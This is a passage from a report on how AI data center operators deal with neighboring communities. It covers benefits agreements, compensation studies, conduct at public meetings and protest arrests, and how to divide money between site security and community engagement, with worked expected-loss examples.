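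| Parking | Help pay for residents' parking permits | Truck routes, delivery hours and road repairs |
| Coalition's side | Support the project instead of fighting it | Support limited to the project described in the contract |

The parks clause is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can check whether the developer has spent $1 million. The wage clause is weaker because it sets only a goal, and many of the jobs were with the district's future tenants rather than the developer. A data center landlord has the same problem if its tenant hires most of the staff, so the tenant should also sign the agreement, or the lease should repeat the obligation.

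Los Angeles also made the terms part of its own agreement with the developer, so the city could enforce them. City enforcement matters because a volunteer coalition may fall apart or run out of money for lawyers within a few years, while a data center may operate for decades. The contract should also bind anyone who buys the site.

The agreement did not need clauses on noise, water and electricity, which a data center's neighbors would probably want most. Each of those clauses needs to specify a numerical limit, where it is measured, and what happens if the operator breaches it. For example, a noise clause might limit sound at the nearest home to 45 decibels at night, as measured by an independent engineer, and suspend generator tests until the operator fixes any breach. Residents cannot report a breach of terms they have never seen, so the operator should accept a public version of the whole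 contract.

The coalition's promise to support the project is the most delicate clause. It gives the developer a reason to sign, but it may make the coalition look as if it agreed to keep quiet in exchange for benefits. A fair clause leaves members free to criticize the company, report violations and oppose any expansion. Residents who did not sign can still fight the project.

### When compensation backfires

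In October 2025 developers withdrew a data center proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, after the mayor told them it faced unanimous defeat. According to Levy, the project would have funded half the city's budget. The mayor described messages from residents as "999 to one against".

A Swiss study suggests that offering compensation can even reduce support for a facility. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village under consideration for a nuclear waste repository. About 51 percent said they would accept it. When the same people were asked to suppose that parliament had also decided to compensate every resident each year, acceptance fell to about 25 percent. Offering more money changed almost nobody's mind. The economists concluded that payment had weakened people's sense of civic duty. An offer of cash can also look like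 a bribe, or make residents suspect that the danger is greater than officials admit.

The finding may not carry over fully to data centers. Switzerland had to put its nuclear waste somewhere, but few people feel a duty to host a private company's servers, so payment would destroy less goodwill. In its June survey, the National Security Institute asked 2,642 people who did not already support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent would need more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million.

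Even that payment would leave about half of the non-supporters unconvinced. Non-supporters were about 83 percent of the sample, so total support would rise to roughly 58 percent if everyone did as they said. The survey asked only non-supporters about money, so it could not detect the effect seen in Wolfenschiessen, where an offer of money put off people who had been willing.

Fair procedure seems to help, though the evidence is mostly correlational. In a 1993 study, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues compared 29 attempts to site waste facilities in the United States and Canada. Attempts were more likely to succeed where the community trusted the developer and thought the facility suited its needs. However, successful projects may have created some of that trust.

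A company should therefore settle safety, noise and water before asking residents whether they want to discuss compensation at all. Money tied to a particular harm, such as soundproofing for the nearest homes, is easier to defend than payment for supporting the project. Any offer should be public and the same for supporters and opponents, and residents must remain free to refuse the data center.

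### Campaigners who want AI development stopped

Some people fight data centers because "what they oppose is AI", as Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Bove. A quieter cooling system would not address their objection, and offering them a local park in return for silence would confirm their suspicions about the company.

Critics of AI development need to hear from someone who can speak for the lab's policy on it, which a site liaison usually cannot. If they ask whether the lab would pause if its rivals did, the lab can state its conditions and how outsiders could check. If it would not pause, it should say so and explain why. The lab should not require protests to end before it agrees to meet, or consider the meeting a failure because they continue. At a leased site, the landlord should bring in the tenant, since it can't answer for another company's models.

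Some campaigners also live near the data center. A woman who wants a worldwide halt to AI may still have a well that runs dry, and she deserves the same reply about it as anyone else. The company also shouldn't assume that residents who mention only water secretly oppose AI. It can ask everyone what would have to change for them to accept the project, and believe people who say that nothing would.

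Promises from AI companies are less likely to reassure people who distrust those companies. In the Annenberg survey, 68 percent of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by Americans for Responsible Innovation, surveyed 2,202 registered voters in July. The largest group, 42 percent, saw benefits in data centers but wanted companies to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules. Another 29 percent thought the costs outweighed the benefits. Binding rules and outside inspections could therefore reassure many people who doubt voluntary pledges, but they would not satisfy someone who wants no advanced AI at all.

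### Closed comment and arrests at meetings

A poorly run public meeting can undermine a company's good engagement program. Police had arrested 37 people in 2026 for protesting against data centers, by the count in Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting* (2026). One was a farmer in Oklahoma who went a few seconds over his speaking time, and another was a teacher in Kansas who clapped after someone else spoke against a project. Few people who saw either arrest would believe an official who said their views were welcome.

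Officials have reason to be nervous. *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) reported that councils were closing public comment as threats continued. In Marshall, Michigan, police warned council members of a credible death threat ten days after the council passed a one-year moratorium. Salix, Iowa, postponed a vote on a moratorium because of online threats, then rejected the moratorium 3–2 at a meeting where the mayor called officers into the room.

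Closing public comment because one person wrote a threat punishes everyone and removes one of the few peaceful outlets for anger. Police can investigate the threat and screen people at the door while the hearing continues. American councils may limit speaking time and remove people who seriously disrupt a meeting, but they may not apply the rules only to one side. If someone talks for a few seconds too long, officials should give a reminder and then switch off the microphone, long before they consider an arrest.

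Large crowds are hard to accommodate in one meeting. If 150 people each speak for three minutes, the comments alone take seven and a half hours. A council can spread the comments over several evenings, open an overflow room, draw lots for speaking slots and accept written comments from everyone else, as long as it does all this before the vote.

The company does not run the meeting, but it can support a delay, pay for a larger hall through the town's usual procedures, and keep its own guards out of the room. It should never ask police to remove a critic for being rude. If officers arrest someone for a trivial breach, the company can say publicly that it did not want the arrest and invite that person to finish speaking at a session it hosts.

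## Dividing money between security and engagement

Renting a larger hall for a public meeting might cost a few thousand dollars, while staffing one guard post around the clock can cost more than $600,000 a year. A company needs to pay for both security and engagement, and has to decide how to split the money. Companies report what they spend on protecting executives and announce what they give to towns, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft keep their site security costs private, so outsiders can see only part of the split.

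### The figures companies publish

Executive protection is the best-documented cost because US public companies must report the personal benefits they give their top executives, which usually include home security. The rules do not require companies to report separately what they spend on guarding buildings. Bloomberg Government notes that data center operators may have to disclose some security incidents under more than 50 state laws or federal requirements, but incident reports do not show how much operators budget for security.

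Anthropic's spending on executive security became public in October 2026, when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares. Dina (2026) reports the exact amounts from the filing in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*. In 2025 Anthropic spent $2,745,874 on personal security for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, more than four times his salary. It spent another $1,293,629 on guards, home security and cars for his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The board approved the spending after a security firm studied the risks to both. In 2026 the company also began protecting its chief financial officer, at a cost it has not disclosed.

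Anthropic told investors that attention to AI had "increased physical and informational security risks." It also reported threats to employees' safety and attempts to obtain confidential information by physical or digital means. Lin (2026) points out in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* that the company did not date the threats or give its executive security costs for 2024, so outsiders cannot tell whether those costs rose sharply in 2025. The costs may well have risen since. The security firm Liferaft counted seven times as many digital threats against AI executives and data centers in May 2026 as in late February. Liferaft sells threat intelligence, so it benefits when companies worry about such threats, but the April attacks in San Francisco gave companies good reason to worry.

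Meta reported about $8.5 million in direct security costs for its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2025, plus a $14 million allowance for protecting him and his family. The total is more than eight times what Anthropic spent on Dario Amodei. The table lists these amounts alongside the main engagement figures and an estimate for guards.

| Spending | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, protecting Dario Amodei, 2025 | $2.75 million | Securities filing |
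| Anthropic, protecting Daniela Amodei, 2025 | $1.29 million | Securities filing |
| Meta, protecting Mark Zuckerberg, 2025 | $22.5 million | Securities filing; includes the allowance |
| Meta, advertisements about data centers, late 2025 | More than $6 million | Press report; eight states and Washington, D.C. |
| OpenAI's partners, infrastructure and water in Wisconsin | At least $175 million | A promised total, not a yearly cost |
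| One guard post, staffed around the clock | $630,000 to $750,000 a year | Estimate from a robot maker's figure |

Only the three executive protection figures can be compared, and only roughly, because an allowance may be more or less than the protection costs. Meta is the only company in the table with figures for both security and engagement. It spent more than three times as much on protecting one man for a year as on a few months of advertising, but this does not show which it favors, because the table leaves out its guards and its grants to towns. The $175 million in Wisconsin may include pipes or roads that the data center needs anyway. Such work can still help residents, but a company should not count the full cost as a gift to them.

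As a rough estimate, ten guard posts would cost $6.3 to $7.5 million a year at the rate in the table. At Hawesville, Kentucky, where Anthropic's 20-year lease averages about $950 million a year, that would be less than 1 percent of the rent. A year of guarding would equal about 0.05 percent of the $14 billion that the buildings and equipment will cost. These percentages are a poor guide to whether a site has enough guards, because they depend heavily on chip prices. If the same building held servers worth twice as much, security would be a smaller share of the total cost, but thieves would have more reason to come.

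### What the AFCOM survey measured

AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, surveys the industry every year. In the 2026 survey, 84 percent of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the previous 12 to 24 months, according to *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026). The most common changes were more comprehensive surveillance, stricter vetting of vendors and contractors, and stronger perimeters and access controls.

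AFCOM first asked the question in 2025, when 78 percent reported a change, according to Business Wire. The two surveys cover overlapping periods, so an operator that added cameras in late 2024 could have answered yes both times. An operator that rewrote its visitor policy also counts the same as one that doubled its guards, so the 84 percent is evidence of widespread attention to security but not of how much anyone spent.

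In 2026, 61 percent of respondents placed human threats among their top concerns, ahead of ransomware at 58 percent. The share citing human threats had already risen from 40 percent in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025, so most of the increase came before the attacks of April 2026. The category includes insiders as well as outsiders, and contractor vetting was one of the most common responses, so the survey doesn't justify building a higher fence against protesters.

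### What opposition costs

Most published estimates of the cost of opposition come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 at the end of March.

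The $130 billion is the combined value of the blocked and delayed projects, not the money their developers lost. In Data Center Watch's total, a campus that opens two months late counts as much as one of the same value that never opens. The average project in the count was worth about $1.7 billion. If its developer had spent a tenth of that, or $170 million, and was paying 8 percent a year to finance it, a six-month delay would cost about $7 million in interest. Lost rent could make the loss much larger, but the total would still be far below $1.7 billion.

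The cause of a delay is also hard to establish. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cites an estimate that perhaps half of the data centers due to start operating in 2026 will be late, and names trouble getting electricity as a big reason. A project waiting for a transformer and facing a lawsuit could appear in a count of opposition even if it would have been late without the lawsuit. Data Center Watch does not explain in its free summary how it handles such cases, and it sells the project-level data that might settle the question. The count of groups is similarly ambiguous, because it can rise when people form new groups or when researchers find old ones.

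Data Center Watch called the first quarter of 2026 a "structural shift rather than a cyclical spike" and said it roughly matched all of 2025. The match is loose, since The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $156 billion. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. One lower quarter does not show that opposition is fading, but a company that planned around the first quarter alone would probably overestimate the risk.

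Some of that risk is beyond any single company's control. Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. Data Center Watch (2026) reported in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that, by September, local and state governments were increasingly adopting restrictions before anyone had proposed a particular project. A developer can spend generously in one town and still be blocked by a statewide moratorium.

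### What mining companies learned

Mining companies have faced similar disputes for longer, and researchers have had more access to their accounts. *Costs of Company-Community Conflict in the Extractive Sector* (Davis and Franks, 2014) draws on 45 confidential interviews, mostly with people in the industry, and an analysis of 50 serious or prolonged conflicts over mines and energy projects. A mine that costs $3 to $5 billion to build loses roughly $20 million for every week of delayed production, mainly in lost sales. At one Latin American mine, a nine-month delay during construction added $750 million to the cost, or about $19 million a week.

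At the same ratio, a $2 billion data center would lose about $10 million a week, or $100 million over a ten-week delay. This estimate is rough because the two industries differ. A mining company has to reach an agreement with the people who live near the ore or give up the deposit, while a data center developer can often build somewhere else, so a refusal may cost the developer less. But chips lose value quickly, so a delay after the servers have arrived could cost more than the same delay at a mine.

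Companies overlooked managers' time more often than any other cost. One company assumed its managers would spend 5 percent of their time on problems with communities, but in one Asia-Pacific country they spent 35 to 50 percent. An AI company that counts only its advertisements and grants would make the same mistake, because an executive who spends a month trying to save a rezoning vote loses that time for other work.

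Security took up to 10 percent of the annual budget at some mines and energy projects, and that spending was often not connected to the budget for community relations. Davis and Franks retell a case in which a local manager, rewarded for high production and low costs, underpaid local employees. Some of those employees supplemented their wages by telling criminals where to find international staff, whom the criminals then kidnapped. The company's European headquarters paid the ransoms, so the money did not come out of the manager's budget. A data center operator could create a milder version of this problem by rewarding a construction manager for finishing early while another department pays for the lawsuits over night work.

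Spending more on communities did not reliably make a company safer. One interviewee described a company that spent perhaps $60 to $70 million a year on social programs in one country to prevent conflict, yet its employees did not dare wear its logo outside the gate. Interviewees thought hiring good community staff before construction worked better. Many companies instead set the community budget as a percentage of operating costs, so the money arrives after the period when residents most need answers.

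The study cannot show how often conflict occurs, because the researchers chose cases where it had already become serious. Its interviewees also warned against relying on cost-benefit analysis alone. In one case, people occupied part of an oil and gas facility, worked out that this was costing the company $4 million a day, and asked for $300,000 for a hospital. If a company responds only to expensive disruption, people who want something from it have a reason to disrupt it. *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, the journal version of the research by Franks, Davis and colleagues, also discusses the perverse effects of overemphasizing cost.

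### A worked comparison

A company can compare two uses of the same money by estimating the expected loss from each risk, which is the chance of an event multiplied by its cost. Suppose the company has $5 million to spend. It could improve security at a running data center, cutting the chance of a $200 million outage in the coming year from 2 percent to 1 percent. Or it could engage the neighbors of a planned site, cutting the chance of a $100 million delay from 30 percent to 20 percent.

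| | Security | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss before spending | $4 million | $30 million |
| Expected loss after spending | $2 million | $20 million |
| Expected saving | $2 million | $10 million |
| Saving minus the $5 million cost | −$3 million | +$5 million |
| What it would take to break even | An outage costing $500 million | A cut of 5 percentage points |

Engagement is the better investment in this example largely because the delay is so much more likely than the outage. All the figures are invented, and the most doubtful is the 10-point fall in the chance of a delay. The operator can test how much the result depends on that figure. If engagement reduced the chance only to 27 percent, it would save $3 million, and it too would cost more than it saved.

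The comparison also depends on how long the benefits last. A fence may last ten years, while a rezoning vote happens once. If the fence cut the risk of an outage by one percentage point every year, it would save $20 million in total, or about $13 million after discounting at 8 percent a year. Ignoring maintenance, the fence's net benefit would then be about $8 million, compared with $5 million for engagement. An operator that compares one year of a fence with the whole benefit of winning a vote will spend too little on fences.

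Few budgets are all or nothing, so a more useful question is what the next million dollars would achieve. Suppose the first million spent on engagement cuts the chance of the delay from 30 to 25 percent, for an expected saving of $5 million. The second cuts it to 23 percent, saving $2 million, and the third to 22.5 percent, saving $500,000, which is less than it costs. The operator should stop after the second million and see whether the third would do more elsewhere.

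One kind of spending can also undo some of the benefit of the other. If a threatening-looking fence raises the chance of the delay by 2 percentage points, it adds $2 million to the expected loss, which cancels the fence's first-year saving. A second entrance for deliveries might help with both security and engagement by making drivers easier to check and keeping trucks off a residential street.

Outages have many causes besides intruders. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, power problems remained the leading cause of outages with a significant impact. When estimating the benefit of a security measure, an operator should therefore count only the outages it could prevent, which for a fence would exclude those caused by faulty batteries.

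### Minimum standards for people and model weights

This kind of calculation should not decide whether to protect people's lives. US transportation regulators value preventing one death at more than $13 million when they compare safety rules. Suppose a county official who supports a data center faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed over it in the coming year. By that method, removing the risk is worth about $1,300, less than the cost of one guard for a week. The method suits small risks spread across millions of drivers much better than a risk that a company creates for one person, who has not agreed to it and gets none of the savings. The 1 in 10,000 figure is also a guess, and a single credible threat could make it far too low.

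The calculation also fails for theft of model weights, because nobody knows how likely a theft is. If one would cost the company $1 billion and the annual chance is between 0.1 and 10 percent, the expected annual loss is between $1 million and $100 million. A manager could justify almost any budget by choosing a number in that range. Much of the harm might also fall on other people, for instance if the thief used the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a company that counted only its own losses would spend too little.

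A better approach is to set minimum standards first and use the calculation to divide the remaining money. For people, the minimum might include exits that work during a protest, guards who can reach an alarm within a fixed time, and a person responsible for passing threats to officials and the police. For model weights, it might include a rule that no one can copy them alone. Neighbors need a minimum too, such as emergency warnings and a limit on noise at night, and the company should not withdraw these protections just because it expects to win a vote.

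Minimum standards still need a limit. RAND's experts could not agree on what it would take to stop the most capable states, and a company that tried to remove every risk would never open. But a company can choose which attackers it intends to stop, have outsiders test whether it can, and delay moving model weights into a building that fails the test. If it cannot afford that minimum, it should not keep weights there. It cannot count a community fund as security spending, or expect better security to reduce the noise residents hear at night.

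### Does visible security lower trust?

Guards and high fences can make a place look dangerous even when they make it safer. Research on other buildings gives this some support, though most of it measures how safe people feel rather than whether they trust the owner. In a 2011 review of research on metal detectors in schools, Abigail Hankin, Marci Hertz and Thomas Simon found only seven studies that met their criteria. The studies did not establish whether the detectors reduced violence, and some suggested that students felt less safe with them. But violent schools are more likely to install detectors, so the violence may explain some of the fear.

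Georjeanna Wilson-Doenges compared two pairs of gated and ungated neighborhoods in California in a study published in 2000. In the wealthier pair, people behind the gates felt safer but had a weaker sense of community, although crime rates did not differ significantly. She found no significant differences in the poorer pair. Unlike the gated residents in her study, a data center's neighbors live outside the fence, so they may get an unpleasant view without the feeling of safety.

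The United States has debated the security of its embassies for longer. An official panel recommended setting embassies at least 100 feet back from the street after the 1983 bombings in Beirut. After bombers killed more than 200 people at the embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, Congress required that distance by law for new embassies unless officials waive it. Many new embassies went up on large walled sites away from city centers. Critics such as the architectural historian Jane Loeffler argued that they looked like fortresses and cut diplomats off from the people they were there to meet.

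The stronger buildings did have benefits. In 2003 the United States moved its Istanbul consulate to a heavily protected hilltop. That November, bombers attacked the British consulate in the old city center instead, and a suspect reportedly told investigators that the American one had been too secure. The protection may have spared the American consulate by diverting the attack to the British one. Securing a data center could similarly divert an attack to someone nearby with less protection, such as a county official.

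The State Department later tried to make its buildings less forbidding. At the embassy in London, which opened in 2018, a pond and landscaping partly serve as a perimeter wall. Some members of Congress complained that the new design approach cost more and took longer. Both sides relied mainly on the experience of diplomats, architects and security officers rather than on measurements of local opinion. Foreigners who distrust an American embassy may also be reacting to American policy, and a less forbidding building would not change their minds.

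None of this evidence comes from data centers. It is too weak to justify leaving out a barrier that a site needs, but it is a good reason to choose the less hostile of two designs that protect equally well. The operator can also test the effect before building. It could show each resident one of two drawings of the same site and ask how much they trust the company. One drawing would have a bare steel fence, and the other would have a planted bank in front of the fence. If the drawings are assigned at random, a large enough difference in the answers would probably be due to the design.

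For the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in trust from 50 to 40 percent, about 385 people have to see each drawing. Detecting a drop to 45 percent takes about 1,560 people per drawing. Saline Township has only about 3,000 residents, so an operator would have to combine answers from several towns to detect a drop that small. A drawing also leaves out how the guards behave, which may matter more to neighbors than the fence does.

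### Measuring what the money achieves

Serious attacks are too rare for an operator to judge its security by counting them, but it can measure whether its defenses work in tests and routine use. Engagement produces more events to count, but many of the obvious measures create the wrong incentives.

| Aim | Useful measure | Misleading measure |
|---|---|---|
| Guards arrive in time | Time from alarm to arrival in unannounced drills | Number of guards |
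| Entry controls work | Share of test intruders whom staff stop | Months without a reported breach |
| Residents can rely on promises | Share of promises kept on time, as checked by an outsider | Money spent on the community |
| Residents trust the operator | Change in trust compared with similar towns | Number of people at the open day |
| Critics can speak freely | Police calls and security files that involved no threat | Number of protests |

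Interviewees told Davis and Franks that a year without blockades is weaker evidence of good community relations than a year without accidents is of safety. Residents may be content, or they may have given up on being heard. One mining company nevertheless tied a vice president's bonus to having no days lost to community unrest. Such a bonus could encourage a manager to listen to residents, but it could equally encourage paying off the loudest people or calling the police early. An AI company that uses a similar target should also check how the manager met it.

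Surveys of trust need a comparison group because opinion is changing everywhere. Suppose 40 percent of residents trust an operator before it starts an engagement program and 35 percent do a year later, while trust in a similar town without a program falls from 42 to 27 percent. The program may have prevented a further drop of 10 points, even though the first town's figures alone would make it look like a failure. Opposition rose so quickly in the Annenberg survey that a before-and-after comparison could easily mislead.

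The company can strengthen the comparison by starting its program in a few towns chosen at random and extending it to the others a year later. An independent firm should ask the questions, ideally of the same people each time, and publish the results even if they are unfavorable to the company. Residents are more likely to answer honestly if they know the security team will never see their names.

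Someone then has to be able to move money in response. At one extractive company that Davis and Franks describe, the security department gives a committee from several departments a monthly report of incidents such as blocked roads, with their estimated cost. Staff said the system helped them justify spending on prevention. A data center operator could give a similar committee control of both budgets and access to the drill times and complaints log. If half of a month's alarms came from people walking up to the gate to complain about noise, the committee could pay for quieter fans instead of another guard.
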